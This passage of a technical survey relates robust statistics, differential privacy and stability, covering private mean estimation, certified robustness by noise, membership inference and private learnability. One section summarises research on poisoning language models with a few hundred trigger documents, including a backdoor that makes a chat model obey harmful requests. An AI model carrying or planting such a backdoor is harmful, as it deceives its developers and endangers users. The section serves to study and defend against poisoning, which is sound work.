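In 2023, Asi and colleagues and *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* independently showed that the mechanism is accurate whenever the estimator is robust. Suppose answers have d coordinates and lie within a distance R of zero. Since a continuous range contains infinitely many answers, the mechanism scores t by how many records must change for the estimator to return something within a small distance ρ of t. The proof then compares volumes:

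1. All answers within ρ of the robust estimate have a score of 0.
2. The region of all possible answers has at most (R/ρ + 1)^d times the volume of the region in step 1.
3. The mechanism therefore returns an answer with a score above k with probability at most e^(−kε/2) · (R/ρ + 1)^d.
4. This is at most p if k = (2/ε) · (d · ln(R/ρ + 1) + ln(1/p)).
5. An answer with a score of at most k lies within ρ of what the estimator returns on some dataset with k false records. If the estimator tolerates k false records, that output is within α of μ.

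The private answer then has an error of at most α + ρ, except with probability 2p. (Asi and colleagues state the theorem with a slightly looser bound of 4α.)

k increases sharply with d. With R = 100, ρ = 0.1, p = 0.01 and ε = 1, k is 23 for a single number, or 0.23% of a sample of 10,000. For 100 coordinates it is about 1,390, or 14% of the sample, and for 1,000 coordinates it is larger than the sample, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

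In one dimension, the two directions together give an equivalence. For a statistic between −1 and 1, and under mild conditions, the lowest error that any ε-private algorithm can reach is the same, up to a constant factor, as the lowest error against an adversary who corrupts a fraction

τ ≈ log n / (nε).

Ignoring the logarithm, this is 1/ε records. Both error rates allow a failure probability that shrinks as a power of 1/n. The result is about how hard a task is, so a particular robust estimator, such as the plain median, may still not be private. In d dimensions, Asi and colleagues prove only that the two errors agree to within a factor of about d.

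### Estimating the mean of a normal distribution

The factor of d in the general theorem doesn't prevent optimal results on some high-dimensional problems. Take a normal distribution in d dimensions whose coordinates are independent with standard deviation 1. One robust estimator of its mean is the Tukey median. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the records on one side of any plane through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. Ignoring constants, its error is √(d/n) + τ. Asi and colleagues replace τ with the fraction that their theorem requires, which gives a private error of about

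√(d/n) + d · ln(Rn/d) / (nε).

With d = 100, n = 100,000 and R = 100, the first term is 0.032. The second term, which the privacy requirement adds, is 0.012 at ε = 1 and 0.12 at ε = 0.1.

*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* gets a sharper result by using the estimator's error at every level of corruption. The number of records needed for error α is about

d/α² + d/(αε) + d · ln R / ε.

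For d = 100, α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and R = 100, the three terms are 40,000, 20,000 and 4,600. The range R now matters much less, because an adversary must corrupt about half the sample to produce an answer far from the truth, so such answers have very high scores. Pure privacy always requires some limit on R, but an approximately private algorithm can avoid this limit by first testing privately whether the data are well behaved, as in propose-test-release, and then choosing only among answers with low scores.

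### Where the general bound is loose

Suppose we want to estimate every coordinate of the mean to within α, even if many small errors add up to a large total distance. Without privacy, about (log d)/α² records are enough. The general theorem adds d/(αε) and (d · ln R)/ε records. This is too many, because the proof uses only the largest error in any coordinate and allows for every combination of errors up to that size.

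An adversary can't produce all of these combinations. Corrupting a fraction τ of the records makes it possible to hide a shift of the mean by a total distance of about τ. The adversary could move one coordinate by 0.01, but not 10,000 coordinates by 0.01 each, since that would be a total distance of 1. A well-designed robust estimator therefore has far fewer reachable answers than the theorem counts. With this observation, *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* replaces the term d/(αε) with

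d^(2/3)/(αε^(2/3)) + √d/(αε).

For d = 10,000, α = 0.01, ε = 1 and R = 10, the total falls from about 1.1 million records to 170,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The better analysis requires details of the estimator beyond its robustness.

### Computing the scores

Scores for the median can be found just by counting. For most estimators, the obvious method is to search through every way of changing k records, and even the Tukey median is slow to compute in high dimensions. The general conversion therefore preserves accuracy but not speed.

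*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* gives fast versions for some problems by replacing the exact score with one from the sum-of-squares method. This turns a hard search into a convex optimization problem that can be solved in polynomial time. The result was the first polynomial-time private estimators of the mean and covariance of a d-dimensional normal distribution that need a nearly optimal number of records. When both the mean and covariance are unknown, that number grows as d². Among earlier polynomial-time methods that were both private and robust, *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* needed about d^8 records, and later work needed about d^3.5. For d = 20, d² is 400, d^3.5 is about 36,000 and d^8 is about 26 billion.

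No comparable shortcut exists for an arbitrary program. *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (Linder, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2025) studies how to make a program's numerical output private when one can only run the program and see what it returns. Its methods run the program on the dataset and on versions with up to about log(1/δ)/ε records removed. For 1,000 records, ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, up to 14 records are removed, and there are about 10^31 ways to choose them. The paper proves that no method with similar accuracy can use far fewer runs. The number of runs rules out this approach for neural networks, where a single training run may take weeks.

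Two results from 2026 pursue a more demanding goal, an estimate close to the average of the honest records as well as to the population mean. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, needed this because they started with a prior, a distribution that describes what an analyst believes about the mean before seeing the data. With a normal prior centred on zero, the best estimate is the sample mean, shrunk towards zero by a known factor. To release this estimate privately, they first had to estimate the sample mean robustly. One false record can move a sample mean anywhere, so the target is the mean that the sample had before the corruption.

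In a standard case, Chen and colleagues' slow algorithm comes within about d/(εn) of the best estimate. Their polynomial-time algorithm has an additional error of about d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2) · n^(3/4)). For d = 100, n = 100,000 and ε = 1, these errors are 0.001 and 0.006, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while the sampling error is 0.032. Privacy therefore adds little to the total error with either algorithm. Chen and colleagues also give evidence that no efficient algorithm with a very small failure probability can match the slow algorithm's accuracy. This evidence relies on a standard heuristic for predicting which problems efficient algorithms can solve.

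### How far the estimate itself moves

Robustness is usually defined by the distance between the estimate from corrupted data and the true value. This distance can greatly overstate how far corruption moves the estimate from its value on the honest sample. For example, the median of 10,000 records from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has a sampling error of about 0.01. Corrupting one record typically moves the median by only about 0.0001, but its distance from the true value is still about 0.01.

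Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, measure this movement directly. The empirical sensitivity of an estimator is the largest distance between A(S) and A(S′) when the adversary changes a fraction τ of a typical sample S. This has the general form of a stability condition, with typical samples as the inputs. For normal distributions in d dimensions, they proved that any estimator of the mean with the best possible error, √(d/n), has an empirical sensitivity of at least about

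τ + √(τd/n).

The first term arises because an accurate estimator has to follow a real shift in the population, and an adversary can imitate a shift of size τ. The second arises even if the replacement records are drawn from the original population. An accurate estimate varies from sample to sample by about √(d/n), and a fraction τ of the records contributes about that fraction of the variance, so redrawing them moves the estimate by about √(τd/n). With d = 1,000, n = 10,000 and τ = 1%, the terms are 0.01 and 0.03. The slow robust estimator of Chen and colleagues matches the bound up to logarithmic factors, so an accurate estimator can come close to this limit on stability.

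### Poisoned language models

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can therefore poison the training data, for example to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. Under that assumption, large models would be safer because they are trained on more data, and even 0.1% of it would be more text than most attackers could plant.

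In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

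Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity (how unpredictable text is) of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

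The attack worked at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, with final increases above 200, but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

In further experiments, Souly and colleagues again found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They resumed the training of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, and the finding held even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

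Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. More complex behaviours may need more poisoned documents.

If 250 false values from a fixed range enter an average, their effect shrinks in proportion as the honest data grow. A backdoor's effect need not shrink this way, because if no honest document contains the trigger, all the training text that shows what follows the trigger is poisoned, however large the rest of the dataset is. The attack also hardly changes the model's average loss, because ordinary inputs don't contain the trigger. A robustness guarantee for average accuracy could therefore hold for a model with a working backdoor.

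### The group-privacy arithmetic

Differential privacy does apply to backdoors, because it covers every set of outputs, including the set of models that write gibberish after a given trigger. Like the results of Souly and colleagues, its guarantee depends on the number of changed records and not on their share of the data. Suppose a developer trains a model with ε = 2 and δ = 0, counting each document as one record. If 250 documents are poisoned, group privacy allows the probability of a backdoor to grow by a factor of

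e^(250 · 2) = e^500 ≈ 10^217.

This bound guarantees nothing in practice. To keep the factor e^(250ε) no larger than e, ε has to be at most 1/250, or 0.004. A backdoor that would appear in one clean training run in a million would then appear in at most about 2.7 poisoned runs in a million. At ε = 0.06 the factor is e^15, or about 3.3 million, so the same backdoor could appear in every poisoned run without violating the guarantee.

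A factor as small as e may be stricter than necessary, because a clean model is extremely unlikely to write gibberish after one particular phrase that an attacker made up. If that probability were 10^(−20), multiplying it by 10^18 would still leave only a 1% chance of a backdoor, and ε could be as high as 0.166. But nobody can measure such a small probability by training models. The contribution of a positive δ also grows with the number of poisoned documents. With 250 documents, it is about 430δ at ε = 0.004 but more than 10^18 · δ at ε = 0.166, so the guarantee at ε = 0.166 would need a δ far below 10^(−18).

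These figures are upper limits on the harm, so a model trained with ε = 2 might still resist the attack. Souly and colleagues poisoned the data of models trained without DP-SGD. The clipping and noise in DP-SGD might be enough to stop a backdoor from forming, even when the proof can't rule one out.

The bound also depends on what counts as a record. If all 250 documents came from one website and the developer counted each website as one record, ε = 2 would limit the factor to e², or about 7.4. An attacker could get around this by spreading the documents over many websites. Hiding an entire website's contribution also takes much more noise than hiding one document.

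## Robustness to altered inputs

An attacker who can't change the training data may still be able to change the inputs to a trained model. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. For instance, a small sticker on a stop sign can make a self-driving car classify it as a yield sign. Researchers usually limit the size of the alteration, as measured by a norm. The 0-norm counts the changed pixels, so it suits stickers. The 2-norm is the ordinary length of the change, and the ∞-norm is the largest change to any one pixel. Both suit faint changes spread over the whole image.

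Robustness to altered inputs becomes a question of stability if we treat a single test input as the dataset, its pixels or words as the records, and the trained model's prediction as the algorithm. Pinot and colleagues showed that differential privacy and robustness are then defined the same way, if both measure closeness by the Rényi divergence and robustness must hold at almost every input. In practice, definitions of robustness usually allow some share of inputs to fail.

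### PixelDP

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, by Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues, turned this connection into a defence called PixelDP. It classifies an image as follows:

1. Run the first part of the network, built so that an alteration of a given size can move its result only by a limited distance.
2. Add Laplace or Gaussian noise scaled to that distance.
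3. Run the rest of the network on the noisy result to get a score between 0 and 1 for each class.
4. Repeat with fresh noise, average the scores, and return the class with the highest average.

The noise makes the result of step 2 differentially private with respect to the pixels. As long as the later layers don't use the original image again, step 3 is post-processing and preserves this guarantee. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the details of those layers, so Lecuyer and colleagues could apply the method to Inception, a large network for ImageNet. Earlier certified defences had worked only on small networks.

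Differential privacy limits how far each average score can move. An alteration can raise a score s to at most e^ε · s + δ, and can lower it to no less than (s − δ)/e^ε. No permitted alteration can therefore change the prediction if

top score > e^(2ε) · runner-up score + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

With scores of 0.75 and 0.25, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.680 + 0.026 = 0.706. The top score exceeds this, so the prediction is certified. After the worst alteration, the top score is still at least 0.449 and the other is at most 0.422. With scores of 0.70 and 0.30 and the same ε and δ, the right-hand side is 0.842. The top score is below this, so the prediction is not certified, although it may still be robust.

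In privacy, δ can stand for a small chance of a complete leak. Here it only reduces the margin, so a certificate based on the true average scores has no exceptions. But the network estimates those averages from a finite number of noisy runs, so in practice the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence.

### Randomized smoothing

In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter found the exact robustness guarantee that adding Gaussian noise provides. Their method, randomized smoothing, adds noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies many noisy copies of the image, and returns the most common class.

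Suppose this class gets a share p of the votes, and an attacker then moves the image by a 2-norm distance r. To find the lowest share the class could now get, think of the classifier as a statistical test that sees one noisy copy and has to decide whether it came from the original or the altered image. The worst possible classifier for the defender is the test that best tells them apart. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test compares the probabilities of the copy under the two hypotheses. With Gaussian noise, this amounts to checking on which side of a plane the copy lies. The class therefore keeps a share of at least

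Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which is above one half whenever r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With smoothing, a vote of 75% certifies a radius of 0.67σ. If PixelDP adds the same noise to the pixels, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 correspond to an alteration of 0.32σ. The radii differ because PixelDP uses a single pair (ε, δ), which is one point on the curve that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε, while smoothing uses the whole curve. A better pair would raise PixelDP's radius to about 0.64σ in this case, but for scores of 0.99 and 0.01 the best pair gives about 1.3σ, compared with 2.3σ for smoothing.

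*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) calls this curve the privacy profile. It proves that the profile contains the same information as the best trade-off between false alarms and misses in a statistical test, so either can be used to produce the certificate.

The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9993, which certifies a radius of 3.2σ. A larger radius requires more copies or more noise, and more noise makes the image harder to classify.

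### Words instead of pixels

Words can't move by a small distance, so certificates for text often count changed tokens and use random deletion or masking as the noise. Suppose a classifier keeps each token with probability q and takes a vote over many thinned copies of a text. An attacker who replaces k tokens affects a copy only if at least one of them survives. The vote share therefore changes by at most

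1 − (1 − q)^k.

To protect a 90% vote, the chance that a random sample of the input includes a replaced token has to stay below 0.4. If each token is kept with probability q, then q can be as high as 22% for two replaced tokens but only about 5% for ten, so the classifier would have to work from about one word in twenty. A guarantee for ten replaced tokens also doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt.

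Chatbots raise a further difficulty because their answers don't fall into a few classes. A developer can certify a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless, but certifying free-form replies would require a rule for when two replies count as the same. The 2026 frameworks discussed below were tested on handwritten digits and small photographs, so their results provide little evidence about language models.

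### Private training without robust predictions, and the reverse

The shared mathematics doesn't make a privately trained model robust. For example, any privately trained image classifier with two classes can be modified to reverse its answer when the brightness of the top-left pixel is exactly 137. The modified classifier is still private because post-processing preserves privacy. If one image in 256 has that value, the accuracy changes by at most 0.4 percentage points, but an attacker can reverse any prediction by changing that one pixel.

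Robust predictions don't make training private. A smoothing certificate holds regardless of how the developer trained the network, even if the model file contains the entire training set. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* that PixelDP doesn't protect the training data.

Phan and colleagues wanted to combine both guarantees with adversarial training, a common defence that alters training images to raise the model's loss and then trains on the altered versions. An altered image still depends on the private record it came from, so using it can leak information. Their method adds noise to each record before creating the adversarial examples, which makes the altering step post-processing. Noise in the inputs and hidden layers also provides the robustness certificate. They report that the method made private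 networks notably more robust in tests on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

### Adversarial training and membership inference

Without such protection, adversarial training can expose the training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was used to train a model. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran such attacks on image classifiers trained with six defences. The attacker saw equal numbers of training images and new ones, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The main attack labels an image as a training image if the model's confidence in the correct class exceeds a threshold. In one version, the attacker first alters the image to lower that confidence.

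All six defences made membership easier to detect. The table gives results for a widely used form of adversarial training, which alters each image in a series of small steps that increase the loss. The membership figures are for the more successful version of the attack, with the best threshold.

| Dataset | Accuracy on altered training images | Accuracy on altered new images | Membership attack, ordinary model | Membership attack, adversarially trained model |
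|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 99.0% | 77.6% | 55.9% | 68.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 96.9% | 68.1% | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 46.6% | 57.4% | 75.7% |

Adversarial training keeps predictions constant around the training images, but this carries over only partly to new ones. An attacker could therefore alter an image and guess that it was in the training set if the model still classifies it correctly. On CIFAR-10, this guess would be right for 96.1% of training images and 53.4% of new ones, or 74.7% overall. The difference in robustness is enough by itself for an attack almost as accurate as the best one in the table. A training method with ε = 1 and δ = 0 would limit any such attack to an expected accuracy of at most 73%.

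*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), an overview of conflicts between safety goals, gives a similar explanation and still relies on the tests of Song and colleagues. It also describes a practical obstacle to combining adversarial training with DP-SGD. Adversarial training uses several altered copies of each record, and DP-SGD already takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate gradient for every record.

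### Robust overfitting

On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained model was 100.0% accurate on the training set and 87.3% accurate on new images, a gap of 13 percentage points. Under attack, the gap was 49 points. The replace-one identity applies here too, because failure under attack is also a loss. Including an image in training therefore raises the model's chance of withstanding an attack on that image by about 49 points.

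Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter found in 2020 that this gap often widens late in training. Accuracy under attack keeps rising on training images, but on new images it peaks and then falls. They called this robust overfitting and found that stopping training early was an effective remedy.

The stability analysis of gradient descent offers an explanation. It relied on the fact that, for a smooth convex loss and small enough steps, two runs on neighbouring datasets never move further apart when they use the same record. In adversarial training, each run alters the record to raise the loss at its own current weights, so the two runs may train on different images. Let g be the most by which the gradient can differ between two permitted alterations of the same record. Each shared step can then add αₜ · g to the distance between the runs, and the bound from the section on uniform stability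 becomes

β ≤ (2L²/n + L · g) · (α₁ + … + α_T).

Jiancong Xiao and colleagues proved bounds of this kind in 2022. The term 2L²/n shrinks as the dataset grows, but g depends on the size of the permitted alterations, not on n. In the earlier example of ten passes through 10,000 records, ordinary training has β ≤ 0.2. If g is 0.001, adversarial training adds 1 to this bound. With the same number of steps, a larger dataset would not reduce the added term.

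The bound grows with training time, which is consistent with the success of early stopping. But it is only an upper bound and assumes a convex loss, so it doesn't prove that adversarial training of a neural network must lead to overfitting.

### Are privately trained models more fragile?

Experiments disagree about how private training affects robustness. Franziska Boenisch and colleagues reported in 2021 that models trained with DP-SGD were less robust than ordinary ones. They also found that badly chosen settings can leave a private model with uninformative gradients, so attacks that follow the gradient fail and the model looks more robust than it is.

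In 2022, however, Zhang and Bu found that their private models were sometimes more robust than non-private ones when pretrained on public data and trained with suitable clipping and learning rates.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, give a reason to expect DP-SGD to do some harm to robustness. They proved an upper bound on the loss of a small convolutional network under attack. The noise in DP-SGD adds a term to this bound that grows with the square root of the number of training steps, because the noise leaves random weights unrelated to the classes.

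A CIFAR-10 image shows why such weights matter. It consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the noise has left a random weight of typical size s on each number. Changing every number by 4/255 in a random direction shifts the weighted sum by about 0.9s. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the directions so that every change moves the sum the same way, shifting it by about 38s.

Xu and Chen also trained networks with ε = 3 and attacked them with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. The attacks reduced accuracy from 97% to 95% on MNIST and from 58% to 3% on CIFAR-10. When they shrank the MNIST digits so that three quarters of each image was padding, an attack reduced accuracy from 86% to 1%.

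These figures don't show that privacy caused the fragility, because there was no non-private model for comparison. Song and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 model had 0% accuracy under a stronger attack, so low robustness is normal without a defence. In a separate test on artificial data, adding more privacy noise did make some groups of inputs more vulnerable. An upper bound that rises with the noise also doesn't show how much the actual loss rises.

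The disagreement with Zhang and Bu may come partly from pretraining, which can reduce how much private training a model needs. Xu and Chen found that this benefit depends on how similar the public and private data are. When they rotated the private images by 67.5 degrees, the accuracy of a pretrained network fell from 91% to 37%, even without an attack.

### Certificates against backdoors

A backdoor attack changes the training data and adds a trigger to the test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) therefore treats training and prediction as one algorithm that takes a training set and a test input and outputs a class. Its framework finds one privacy profile for the randomness in training and another for the noise at prediction time, then combines them.

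The simplest version uses deep partition aggregation, an existing defence against poisoning:

1. Divide the training records into N parts by a fixed rule.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Make many noisy copies of the test image, and let a randomly chosen model classify each copy.
4. Return the most common class.

If each changed record affects only one part, then R changed records affect at most R models. A randomly chosen model is therefore affected with probability at most R/N. The proof assumes the worst about affected models and uses the noise in the test image to protect the others. If that noise has privacy profile δ_b(ε), the whole procedure has the profile

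δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε).

Suppose 100 models vote and the winning class gets 90% of the votes. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on the test image, the rule certifies the following combinations.

| Changed training records | Permitted 2-norm change to the test image |
|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.28σ |
| 10 | below 1.08σ |
| 20 | below 0.83σ |
| 30 | below 0.50σ |
| 40 | no certificate |

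Another version trains many models with DP-SGD and takes a vote among them. It treats additions and removals separately, checking every combination of R changes, from all additions to all removals. This gives a tighter result than treating all changes alike. A numerical method then adds up the privacy loss across all training steps and the noisy prediction step.

The researchers tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a network pretrained on ImageNet. At the noise level they used for CIFAR-10, after eight passes through the data, a prediction needs about 68% of the votes to be safe from ten added or removed records, and over 99% to be safe from fifty. These figures assume that the test image is unchanged, and they come from an approximation that the researchers found to be close in this setting.

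On both datasets, the method certified more predictions against poisoning than Shijie Liu and colleagues' earlier analysis of DP-SGD. The researchers also found that this analysis wrongly assumed that r changed records could move the sum of clipped gradients no further than one record could, when they can move it up to r times as far.

The certificates take a lot of computation, because the developer has to train many models to estimate the votes and the number of cases to check grows with R. The noise can also reduce accuracy. A certificate doesn't cover poisoned pretraining data or a trigger that changes the test image by more than the permitted distance.

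### Limiting the change to each record

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed may alter each training image only slightly. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026), published in October, presents a framework that can use this restriction more fully than the May framework, which covers such small changes with a looser general bound. The October framework sets separate limits on the number of corrupted records and on the changes to each record's features, its label, and the test input.

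Each model in Rose and Oprea's method trains on k randomly drawn records, with noise added to their features and, if needed, their labels. Suppose k is 100, an attacker has altered 1% of the training images, and each alteration has a length of half the noise's standard deviation. A draw contains no altered image 37% of the time, one 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. When a draw includes altered images, the noise partly hides the changes. Averaged over these cases, the attack can shift the models' vote by at most 15 percentage points. Without feature noise, the attacker could control the vote of any model whose draw included an altered image, and the limit would be 63 points.

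The two frameworks share much of their mathematics. f-divergences are general measures of distance between distributions, and one family of them gives exactly the privacy profile. The May framework can draw on existing privacy analyses of DP-SGD. Rose and Oprea's version makes it easier to combine different kinds of noise and constraints on the attacker, but it covers only replaced records, not added or deleted ones.

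Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment. In one backdoor test, the models had to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. An earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set gave no useful certificates once more than 0.5% of the records were corrupted. With 2% corrupted, the new method still certified correct answers on over 45% of test images.

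The advantage of limiting each change disappears quickly as the limit rises. On MNIST, the certificates were much stronger than those from random draws alone when each image could change by a 2-norm distance of up to 1, but almost the same when the limit was 2. Label noise helped only on tasks with two classes.

Training thousands of models is feasible for small images but not for large language models. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to succeed. By the R/N rule, protecting against that many would take more than 500 separate models, even if their votes were unanimous. The largest model in those experiments trained on about 260 billion tokens, which would leave about 520 million tokens each if divided among 500 models.

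## What stability costs

Ordinary algorithms can solve some learning problems that no stable algorithm can solve, no matter how many records it is given.

The simplest example is learning a threshold, where the label changes from 0 to 1 at an unknown cutoff. An ordinary learner can estimate the cutoff as the smallest training number labeled 1. It errs only on numbers between the true cutoff and the estimate. Those numbers make up more than 5% of the population only if every training example missed the 5% just above the cutoff. With 90 examples, that has probability at most 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. This bound holds for any population, even with infinitely many possible cutoffs.

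### A game of mistakes

The Littlestone dimension shows which problems have a private learner. It comes from online learning, where a learner predicts labels one at a time. Take a class of functions that label every input 0 or 1, and let a learner play against an adversary:

1. The adversary names an input.
2. The learner predicts its label.
3. The adversary announces the correct label. It may choose either one, as long as some function in the class agrees with every label so far.

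The Littlestone dimension of the class is the largest number of mistakes that the adversary can force on the best learner.

With 1,024 possible cutoffs, the adversary can name the number in the middle and declare the learner's prediction wrong. Either label leaves 512 possible cutoffs, so the adversary can do this ten times. If the cutoff can be any real number, the adversary can do this forever, and the dimension is infinite.

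An infinite class can still have a small dimension. Suppose each function gives the label 1 to the points on one straight line in a plane. The learner predicts 0 until it has been wrong twice. Those two mistakes identify two points on the line, which determine the whole line, so the dimension is 2.

### Why thresholds have no private learner

Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018), in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, proved that no approximately private algorithm can learn thresholds over an infinite set of numbers. Suppose an algorithm learns from m examples. The proof runs roughly as follows:

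1. By Ramsey's theorem, which finds regular patterns in any large enough structure, there is a large set of numbers on which the algorithm behaves simply. The probability that it labels x as 1 depends almost entirely on how many training numbers are no larger than x.
2. An accurate learner must give the label 1 rarely to low numbers and often to high ones. The probability therefore jumps by at least about 1/(3m) at some training number v.
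3. Choose a sample with a wide gap around v, and move v within the gap. The jump moves with it.
4. Running the algorithm about m² times on the same dataset shows where the jump is, and so reveals v.
5. Moving v changes only one record, so by composition, all these runs together are still private at a level of about m²ε. Each possible position of v must then have a probability of at least about e^(−m²ε) of being the one found, whichever dataset the algorithm used. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so a gap with many more than e^(m²ε) positions leads to a contradiction.

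For a finite set of N numbers, the proof shows only that m must grow at least as fast as log* N, the number of times the logarithm must be applied to N to reach 1 or less. For the 2⁶⁴ values that fit in a 64-bit computer word, log* N is 5. Some approximately private algorithms have a sample size that depends on N only through log* N, while pure privacy requires about log N examples, which is 64 here, ignoring constants. On a computer, approximate privacy can therefore require few extra examples, but the designer has to fix a finite grid of possible values in advance.

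The impossibility extends to linear classifiers, because a threshold is a linear classifier in one dimension. Private learning becomes possible if a wide margin separates the two classes.

### The exact condition for private learning

A theorem of Saharon Shelah's from mathematical logic shows that every class with an infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily long lists of thresholds, so no such class has a private learner. Bun, Livni and Moran (2020) proved the converse in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*. Together, these results show that a class of yes-or-no functions is learnable with approximate differential privacy exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite.

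The proof of the converse takes an online learner that makes at most d mistakes and trains copies of it on independent samples. If two copies often end with the same function, that function is a stable output. Otherwise, the algorithm picks an input on which two copies disagree, guesses its label at random, and shows the labelled input to the copy that predicted the other label. That copy has then made one more mistake, and the guessed label is correct half the time. A copy that has made d mistakes on correctly labelled inputs must have found the true function, because otherwise it could be forced to make another mistake. Some function is therefore output with at least a fixed probability, and a private vote among many runs can select it.

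All the guesses have to be right, so this probability can be as low as about 2^(−2^d), and the proof needs around 2^(2^d) examples. For d = 5 that is about 4 billion, even without constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem shows which classes have a private learner, but it doesn't provide a practical one. *Ramsey Theorems for Trees* (2024) extended the impossibility result to problems with more than two labels and to functions that leave some inputs unlabelled.

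Learning a class under pure differential privacy requires more than a finite Littlestone dimension, and some classes of dimension 2 cannot be learned this way. Moran and colleagues show that a class can be learned exactly when its fractional clique dimension is finite. Equivalently, there is a polynomial q such that, for every m, some distribution over functions, fixed before seeing the data, produces a function that fits any given m examples labelled by a member of the class with probability at least 1/q(m).

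For example, suppose each function in a class labels a single value 1 and every other value 0. If we label each value at random, choosing 1 with probability 1/100, the result fits 99 different examples labelled 0 and one labelled 1 with probability 0.01 · 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37%. Fair coin tosses would fit the same 100 examples with probability only 2^(−100). For m examples, choosing 1 with probability 1/m gives a fit with probability about 1/(2.7m), so this class has a purely private learner.

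### Subgroups with one training example

Even when a stable learner exists, it may have to be less accurate. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed why this happens when data contain many rare subgroups. Feldman measures how strongly an algorithm memorizes the label of record i by

mem(i) = P(correct on xᵢ after training with record i) − P(correct on xᵢ after training without it).

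The average of this quantity over the training set is essentially the generalization gap, as in the replace-one identity.

Suppose a classifier has to sort photographs of beetles into ten equally common families. Common species make up 80% of the population. There are also 1,000 uncommon species, which each make up one photograph in 10,000, and 100,000 very rare species, which each make up one in a million. Nobody can predict the family of an uncommon or very rare species from the other species.

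In a training set of 10,000 photographs, an uncommon species appears exactly once with probability 37%, and a very rare one with probability 1%, so we can expect about 368 uncommon species and 990 very rare ones with a single photograph each. Memorizing the labels of the uncommon species is clearly worthwhile, because those species account for 3.7% of new photographs. Memorizing the other 990 labels is almost useless, because their species account for only 0.1%. But a single photograph doesn't show how common its species is, so the learner has to memorize all 1,358 labels to get the benefit of the 368.

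A learner that memorized none of them would be right about these species only 10% of the time, which would add 3.4 percentage points to its error. The limit for random labels also applies here, so a private learner with ε = 1 and δ = 0 would be right at most 27% of the time. Its error would still be at least 2.8 points higher than that of a learner that classified these species perfectly.

Feldman's theorem generalizes this calculation. If a dataset has n records and subgroup j makes up a share pⱼ of the population, each single example that the learner fails to fit adds on average at least

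τ = Σⱼ pⱼ²(1 − pⱼ)^(n−1) / Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)^(n−1)

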